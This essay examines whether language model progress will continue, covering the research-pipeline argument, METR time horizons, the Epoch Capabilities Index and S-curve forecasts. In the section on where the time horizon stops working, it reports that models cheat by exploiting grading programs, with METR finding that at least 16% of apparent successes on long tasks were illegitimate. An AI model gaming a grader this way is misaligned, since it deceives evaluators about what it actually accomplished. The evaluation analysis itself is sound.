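# Will language model progress continue? Judging a technology from its research pipeline

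## The argument from the research pipeline and the charge of determinism

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Many people expect these models to keep improving, and one common reason they give is that the next improvements already exist. Some are published methods that no large product uses yet, and others are finished models that a laboratory runs internally but has not released. Together, these results make up the research pipeline. The pipeline argument is that models will keep improving because of what is already in it. Critics reply that its proponents treat a trend as a law of nature. They call this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic along a fixed path and that society adapts to it.

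### How developers make a language model

The work begins with pretraining, in which developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The basic design has changed little. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, notes that the source code of a modern open model still looks very similar to the transformer, the network design published in 2017. But almost all the details have changed, from the number formats to how developers choose the training text.

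Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* describes two further stages of training, a more specialised stretch of pretraining, now often called mid-training, and then post-training. In post-training, the model learns from example answers, from human ratings and, more recently, by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming.

Reinforcement learning is simple in outline. To make R1, the model that shocked the stock market in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took an existing model, V3, and gave it hard problems. DeepSeek then trained the model to do more of whatever had led to right answers and less of whatever had led to wrong ones. This account comes from *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), written by a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

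A finished model can also do better by computing more when it is used. It does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can do more computation on a hard question by writing hundreds or thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before it answers. Models trained to do this are called reasoning models, and many now have a setting for how much reasoning to do. The programmer Simon Willison at first saw little use in them, since the early demonstrations were logic puzzles and counting the letters in "strawberry". He changed his mind when reasoning models got tools. With a search engine, for example, a model can plan a search, go through the results and search again.

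So a laboratory can look for the next gain in several places. Carlini recalls people saying in the autumn of 2024 that language models had plateaued at the level of GPT-4. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to build o1 and o3, and DeepSeek used it to build R1. GPT-4.5, built with the older approach of training a bigger model on more text, did only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark.

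### Benchmarks and the lag before release

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* explains that models soon score close to the maximum on a benchmark, which the field calls saturation, and then somebody writes a harder test whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. A high score also does not necessarily mean that a model is useful. By 2018, language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, put easy and hard tests on one scale by rating each task by the time a human expert needs for it.

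Benchmark scores usually reach the public when a model is released, and by then its maker often has something better. After training a model, the maker still has to test it, check it for dangerous capabilities, and decide whether and when to sell it. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, put the delay at about seven months for GPT-4, counting from the end of pretraining, and at ten months for o1. They think it has shrunk since, because competition pushes companies to release sooner. Their median guess is that access to a company's private information is now about as useful as seeing two and a half months into the future. That estimate is about what helps a safety researcher, and the gap between the models themselves could be larger or smaller.

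A recent case is Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it is a variant of a model METR knew as Model 3, and that Anthropic already had a Model 4 in house. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 3 finished training in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. The public therefore got the older model, about two or three months after its training ended.

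### The pipeline argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Released language models have improved steadily.
2. Better methods and better models already exist that are not yet in any product.
3. Results of this kind usually reach products.
4. So released models will keep improving.

Skarupke comes closest to stating the argument in print. He goes through dozens of changes, most of them small, that made it into released models over two years, and then turns to work that no big model has used. State-space models and linear attention, two alternatives to the transformer's standard attention mechanism that use less compute, have kept improving. He writes that there are many such approaches and that they "have a chance of being adopted". The next big advance will probably come from work that has been under way for years.

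Although "a chance" is weaker than the "usually" of premise 3, Skarupke does not need any particular method to succeed. He thinks of progress as hill climbing in many directions at once, where small steps add up and a few dead ends change little. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, similarly expects piecemeal improvements to keep driving rapid progress even without a breakthrough.

The word "keep" in the conclusion implies continued improvement, but premise 2 describes only a stock of results at one date. Laboratories can improve the next models by releasing what is in the stock, but after that they need new results. An argument for improvement over many years therefore needs a further premise that laboratories will go on finding new results about as fast as they use up the old ones. People who make the argument seldom state this premise.

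### The charge of determinism

Critics say the pipeline argument goes from "this exists" to "this will arrive" without mentioning the people who have to make that happen, which makes an outcome that depends on many choices look inevitable. Before a published method reaches customers, somebody has to pick it out from thousands of others, pay for the chips to test it at scale, fix what breaks, and decide to release it. Any of these people could choose otherwise, and the money could go elsewhere.

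The charge of determinism fits some arguments about AI. In *Nothing Can Stop the AI Revolution* (August 2026), the economist Cowen granted that economic and political circumstances would affect the exact speed of AI's advance, but held that "the logic of artificial intelligence" would do more than anything else to set the pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of thinking in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products from them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms, and they argue that the three move at different speeds. Much of their essay concerns AI's effect on the economy, which they expect to take decades, so one can accept it and still expect each new model to be better than the last.

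Critics can also point to history. Thierry (2026), in a social media thread against the idea that AI is inevitable, mentions genetically modified crops. They dominate American farms but stayed marginal in Europe, where regulation and public opposition held them back, even though the technology and the companies were the same. Carlini's example is the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold again in the next four. Someone in the 1960s might reasonably have expected a base on the Moon. Within about five years the share had dropped by half, and it never recovered. When Carlini wrote, nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972.

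Not everyone who runs a laboratory treats the pace of progress as fixed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. But METR estimated that autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

A defender of the pipeline argument can answer that premise 3 is already about people. It describes what companies have usually done with good research results, and they have had strong reasons to do it. The argument then assumes only that companies will keep behaving as they have, not that technology has an inner logic. The disagreement becomes how far they would keep doing so if investment fell, a new law passed or their leaders changed their minds.

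### Three conclusions that people run together

"Progress will continue" can mean at least three things:

- The next release will be better than the current one.
- The present rate of improvement will hold for some years.
- Progress will reach a named destination, such as human-level AI.

In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) retells a story about airliners that shows how different it is to predict the next improvement in a technology than to predict a much larger advance. Around 1965, aircraft had been getting faster and larger for many years. Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, and the 747 was its second priority. People who inferred that the next airliner would improve on the last were right, because the 747 did. Some people inferred from the same evidence that commercial space travel would soon follow, but sixty years later airliners still largely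 resemble the 747. Supersonic aircraft were loud and cost too much to build and fly. Politics also played a part. Congress cut the funding for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, as Thierry notes, and two years later the United States banned supersonic flight over land.

Carlini points out that physical laws explain why no tower will ever reach the Moon, and that nobody knows of a comparable law for language models. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims to have found a hard limit, but it does not remove Raffel's worry. Airliners stopped getting faster before they reached any hard limit, because more speed was no longer worth what it cost.

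People who disagree about the future of language models mostly agree that the next release will be better. In 2025, Carlini asked his readers to take seriously two very different futures, and the next model improves on the last in both. In one, models would do most or all economically useful mental work better than human experts within three to five years. In the other, they would get much cheaper and somewhat better but would not upend the world.

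Progress can continue at its present rate only if the effort behind it keeps growing. Raffel cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the cost of training rises roughly fivefold each year, and asks when the gains will stop justifying the expense. METR's forecasts do not settle this question. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that the forecast dates only extrapolate the trend on METR's set of tasks, without allowing for real-world factors or changes in how fast computing power grows.

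A forecast that AI will reach some capability has to explain what would count as reaching it and give a reason to think that the measured trend leads to it. A trend in the length of tasks that models can complete is good evidence of improvement, but weak evidence of when a model could take over a whole job. Many readers took METR's study of task length as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would come within five years, which Second Thoughts calls a misreading.

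### Which evidence bears on which premise

Benchmark scores, task lengths and records of real work are evidence about premise 1, that released models have improved steadily. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is among the newest evidence. It reports on public models and adds that their capabilities are getting harder to measure. Such evidence is about models that people can already use, so it supports conclusions about future models only by extrapolation.

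Papers and unreleased models are the evidence for premise 2, that better things already exist. Anyone can read a paper, but a gain in a small experiment may shrink or vanish in a large model. An unreleased model is stronger evidence because its maker has already trained it, but outsiders can rarely examine it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually wide access to Anthropic's internal data, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

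Testing premise 3, that such results usually reach products, requires counting how many of the methods that looked good when they came out are in use some years later. Skarupke's long list cannot provide this figure because, as he says, he looked only at methods that had made it into released models, which leaves out the failures. Raschka describes one possible failure, process reward models, which score a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Researchers have worked on them for years, and DeepSeek's R1 paper lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, but Raschka still regards judging the reasoning as the logical next step.

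Premise 3 also depends on what companies decide to release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose AI system speeds up its research has every reason to keep that system to itself, and that some important systems may never be released. Premise 3 could then fail while research went faster than ever, and the public would see products stop improving.

Evidence about money, chips, training data and law helps in judging the unstated premise that the pipeline will fill up again, and whether companies will keep releasing the models it produces. It is little help in judging how good today's unreleased models are. It matters most to anyone who expects the next release to be better and wants to conclude that progress will continue at the present rate for several more years. The charge of determinism is also strongest on these questions, because people decide budgets and laws.

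## What has been measured: benchmarks, task length and real work

Premise 1 of the pipeline argument is that released language models have improved steadily. Two widely used scales can test this by comparing GPT-4, released in March 2023, with the models of 2026. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Progress on both has been fast and fairly regular.

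In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google also published data on how often AI agents finish work given to them by the companies' own researchers. AI agents are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. They finished this work much less often than one would expect from the two scales.

### How METR measures task length

METR begins by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timing, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it times know as little about the project as a new employee would. So a two-hour task is one that a newcomer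 could do in two hours, and somebody who already knew the code might need much less time.

METR then connects a model to software that lets it run code and use tools, and has it attempt every task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success on a task from the time that the task takes a human:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log₂ t − a))

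Here t is the human time, a reflects how capable the model is, and b reflects how much its chances of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the fit gives 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. The ratio of these two horizons implies a b of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a little over 40%.

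A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chances vary widely from task to task. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster.

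### The series since GPT-4

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values for recent models in METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026:

| Released | Model | 50% horizon in hours | 95% interval | 80% horizon in hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7 to 10.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 3.3 to 13.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.2 |
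| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 60.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.8 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 | 3.9 to 11.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 3.1 to 12.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 | 8.5 to 55.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 to 6.7 |

METR gets the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and the models' attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals are too wide to separate most neighbouring models. GPT-5.4 came out three months after GPT-5.2 and has a slightly shorter horizon, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

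Noise matters less over several years. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 1,044 minutes for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a factor of 261. That is about eight doublings in 37 months, or one every 4.6 months. The doubling time would be 5.3 months if the true value for Mythos Preview were at the bottom of its interval and 3.8 months if it were at the top, so a more than sixfold uncertainty about the newest model changes the doubling time by only a month and a half. METR fits a line through all the models since 2023 and gets a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

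*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on task length, estimated a doubling time of about seven months over six years. Later estimates are shorter, mostly because recent models have improved faster, but partly because the tasks changed. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models were the same.

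METR also treats the human times as exact, which they are not. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in METR's timings as large as the variation in how fast people do the same task would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend could also still be biased. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and models have improved faster than the chart implies. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this and asked METR for it.

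Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for models than the shorter ones. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

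The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and late 2024, when their time horizon had reached 15 to 30 minutes, according to Metavert. The scale therefore explains some of the speed of those years, but not the later rise from half an hour at most to many hours in about sixteen months.

### Where the time horizon stops working

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take people 16 hours or longer, so success or failure on two or three of them can greatly change a model's measured horizon. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Mythos Preview's horizon was already in that range in the spring of 2026.

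Cheating causes even more trouble, because a model can sometimes get a passing score by exploiting the grading program instead of doing the task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. Other models cheat too. In a review METR published in May, at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were not legitimate.

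Critics also object to METR's choice of tasks. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived because a program grades the result, the model does not have to deal with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. He adds that METR timed a very small group of people drawn from its own circles, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

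In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, praised the care that went into the tasks but thought the vertical axis made little sense. He objected to rating a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and to crediting a model with tasks of a given length when it gets only half of them right.

METR concedes much of this. Its paper listed the differences between its tasks and real ones, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also score substantially lower when METR judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. But METR's evidence supports using human time as a measure of difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time humans needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR has also studied nine benchmarks in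 fields that include mathematics, robotics and self-driving. Horizons differed widely between fields, but most grew at a rate similar to the original seven-month doubling. The criticisms are therefore a stronger reason to doubt a literal reading of a 17-hour horizon than to doubt that horizons have grown.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI combines many models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that gives each AI model a number for its ability and each benchmark two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, following an S-shaped curve like METR's. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared because other models have been tested on both benchmarks. Once the best models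 score near the maximum on an old benchmark, their place on the scale depends on their scores on harder ones.

According to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic also has its own version, the AECI.

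The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. At fourteen points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the rule comes from models that have both an ECI score and a time horizon.

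Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a point on such a scale does not always stand for the same amount of progress. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has a scale of AI capability with that property. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but it is unclear how much better, since a small gain at one point on a benchmark can be a bigger advance than a large gain at another.

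If Lewis is right, we can't tell from any chart whether progress is accelerating or slowing, because the answer depends on the units. We can still say that models have kept getting better, which is most of what premise 1 requires.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave the company's first figures on real work. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

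In November, a follow-up *Research acceleration* post extended the data to October and showed that agents' success rate varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models for users.

Naam used such data to work out how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. He got about 9 minutes at Google, from a chart released with its Gemini Argon model, and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He then used ECI scores to estimate what METR's 80% horizon would be for current models, and got results 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

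OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The horizons in the table below are read off, as METR would, from a logistic curve through the two success rates. Each rate is plotted at the midpoint of its group's task lengths on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
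| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 h |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October value at 80% agrees with Naam's. The curve rests on only two points, and the 80% values lie far below the range of the data, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation suggests how Naam and METR could both be right about growth. The length of task that agents complete half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend, while the length they complete reliably hardly changed.

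Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the improvement on long tasks does not depend on the curve.

The 80% horizon may have grown slowly because many failures on short tasks have little to do with length. A researcher may have left out something the agent needed to know, or a tool may have broken. In his September essay, Naam read OpenAI's charts as showing only 86% unaided success on tasks of less than 15 minutes. When agents fail so many of the shortest tasks, the 80% horizon has to be short, and it can stay short while they get much better at long ones.

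The multiples of 33 and 41 also need some caution, because they compare real work with benchmark horizons that METR has not measured. METR's last 80% figure is 3.1 hours, for Mythos Preview, and Naam's estimates for later models assume that the five-point rule still holds. The measured 3.1 hours is about twelve times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That probably understates the gap, since OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October. Naam also notes that an expert in the particular field might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If OpenAI's time estimates assume people who know the project well, that difference could explain much of the gap.

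Changes in OpenAI's success rates are also hard to interpret, because the company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate the models' progress if researchers now delegate harder tasks within each length group, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks agents are good at.

Naam mainly criticizes forecasts such as AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. He acknowledges that its authors have said real tasks might turn out much harder than benchmark tasks of the same nominal length. They still expect roughly the future it describes, and think events are following it more closely than they had anticipated.

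Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a large gap. At one doubling every 129 days, a 33-fold gap would close in about 21 months. His case for much slower progress therefore depends on his claim that reliable task length is growing slowly in real work. The evidence for that claim is less than a year of figures from OpenAI, which changed its method between the two posts. Google has published data for only one period, which isn't enough to measure growth.

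### What the trend is a trend in

METR's series and, to a large extent, the ECI track performance on self-contained tasks with a clear goal and a result that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so developers have been training models most heavily on them. The trend may therefore overstate progress on work without a clear measure of success, such as choosing a research direction.

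METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, and the results did not surprise him.

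A Princeton-based group, whose core team includes Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser, went further and tested agents on whole research projects. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the group obtained the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of credit and computing power to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. When criticized, they added caveats and carried on. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the work. But some faults, such as leaving more than half of the model budget unspent, do not depend on the reviewers' judgment.

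METR has also tried to measure research ability in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the total spending, including computing power, at which an AI agent and human experts produce the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR's very uncertain estimate is that each further 1% improvement costs people about $2,500. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models do seem to be getting better at this kind of work, but from a much lower base than in METR's usual tasks.

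Very high reliability also remains unmeasured, although it matters for any job in which one error in a hundred is too many. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If the curve for Mythos Preview remained accurate at 99% reliability, the model's horizon at that level would be three or four minutes.

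## How far a trend line can be trusted

Predicting later models from the measured trend requires extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. The usual objection is that no exponential goes on forever. An epidemic slows down once few people are left to infect, and airliners stopped getting faster, as in Raffel's story. On this view, METR's chart shows the lower part of an S-curve, which starts out almost exponential and then levels off at a ceiling.

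Almost everyone agrees that the trend will bend in the very long run. They disagree about when, and data from before the bend contain very little information about that.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and starts to flatten. Long before t₀ the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve almost coincides with an exponential:

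E(t) = K · e^(r(t − t₀))

Dividing L by E and rearranging gives a simple result:

1 − L/E = L/K

When an S-curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below its matching exponential. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below, and at 10% it is 10% below. The gap reaches 50% only at the inflection point.

METR's data are too imprecise to show a 10% shortfall from an exponential trend. If an exponential fitted to earlier models predicted a time horizon of 19.3 hours for the best model of April 2026, a curve that levels off at 174 hours, about a working month, would predict 17.4 hours, which is what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. With a ceiling ten times as high, about a working year, the curve would predict 19.1 hours. METR's 95% interval for that model runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, so the measurement is compatible with either ceiling or with no ceiling.

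The slope of the trend is better known than any single point, but it also gives little warning of a slowdown. At 10% of its ceiling, a logistic curve's growth rate has fallen by 10%, which would lengthen a doubling time of 129 days to 143. That is well within METR's interval of 104 to 158 days, so the change would be hard to detect. The bend would be close by then, because a logistic curve takes only a little over three of its original doubling times to go from 10% of its ceiling to half, or about thirteen months at METR's rate.

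### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in AI capabilities might already have begun to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, before the last of their data. METR had also tried a curve of this kind, but found an inflection point far in the future.

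The choice of error measure strongly affects the fitted curve. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a four-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. As a result, the newest few models largely determine their curve.

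Their main proposal is a second model, which treats a language model's ability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and d is the release date. The functions b and r represent the base model and reasoning, each with its own logistic curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The idea is that base models improved exponentially until more data and larger networks became too expensive, and that reasoning then drove further progress, starting with OpenAI's o1. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while METR's keeps rising.

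Ge and colleagues report these errors for the curves they compared:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Product, with logistic curves for base and reasoning | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Product, with flexible splines | 512 |
| Product, with exponentials | 2,875 |

The S-curves look much better, but the paper warns against treating the table as a fair comparison. It measures each curve's error on the same language models used to fit that curve, and its product model has more parameters than METR's exponential. The curves also come from different fitting procedures. This puts METR's exponential at a particular disadvantage, because its fit minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the table reports errors in the horizon itself.

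The paper also contains a theorem about a simplified version of the model, a product of several equally steep logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Such a product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and is flat after the last inflection. Each factor contributes a growth rate that starts high and falls to zero, so the total growth rate can only fall unless somebody adds another factor. The plateau therefore follows from assuming that no further technology arrives. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the question becomes whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that one can answer that only with knowledge of the field.

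Their forecast drew ridicule almost at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) called the paper effectively debunked on the day it appeared, because OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that day. That verdict was premature, since METR had not yet scored the models. The scores came on 20 February and were mixed. *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026) recorded 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, slightly less than its predecessor, GPT-5.2. According to Aigazine, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from six hours to nearly 98. METR later lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 to 12 hours.

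By a rough calculation, the single logistic curve failed in April, two months after the paper, when Mythos Preview became the first model whose whole horizon interval lay above the curve's ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection, and METR then put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling cannot have been much above four and a half hours. METR later raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which would lift the ceiling to about seven hours. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all stayed below that, at 5.7 to 6.4 hours, and even the interval for Opus 4.6 reached down to 5.3 hours.

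The product model is harder to judge because its predictions weren't due to diverge from METR's exponential until July 2026, and by then METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models. Before July, both curves predicted too little progress. At the seven-month doubling time of METR's original exponential, the best model's horizon would have grown from GPT-5's corrected value of 3.5 hours to about 8 hours by April 2026, less than half of what METR measured for Mythos Preview.

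### Curves judged by what they predict

A fairer way to compare curves is a backtest, in which the forecaster fits each curve to the early data and scores its predictions against the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for eight curves and four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch fitted each curve to the first few models and predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the data and repeated this. It ranked the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months.

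The slowest-growing candidate curve was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change.

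A straight line through the logarithm of the time horizon means that the horizon itself grows exponentially. Epoch therefore found that exponential growth in METR's measure had sped up. This is evidence against a slowdown before April 2026. It doesn't test for an S-curve, because none of the eight candidates levels off at a ceiling, though one of them, a line with a possible kink, could have fit a slowdown.

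Several of the faster curves predicted almost as well as the best one, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. A six-month backtest cannot distinguish between these curves because they hardly differ over that period, but they differ enormously over five years.

Another limitation of the winning pair of lines is that nobody could have fitted the second one before the autumn of 2024, because there were no reasoning models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested a forecast from that moment in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the ECI. They extended the trend of the best models as it stood at the start of September 2024, and the line was slightly too low over the next year. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model. They had deliberately picked about the worst date for their method, so the small miss is encouraging.

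However, a small error on their capability scale becomes a larger error in task length. By their conversion, each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69), or about 40. If a forecast is 0.1 units too low, which is less than the gap between o3 and GPT-5, the actual horizon would be about 45% longer than predicted. Errors also grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Their three-year forecast, for October 2028, is a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

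Ho and colleagues also used a program to search the historical data for a change of slope. It found one in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. But the same kind of search, run on simulated data without any acceleration, reported one 38% of the time on average, so a change of slope found this way is weak evidence of a speed-up. Epoch's later backtest is better support, because it tested the two-line description's predictions on models that had not been used to fit it.

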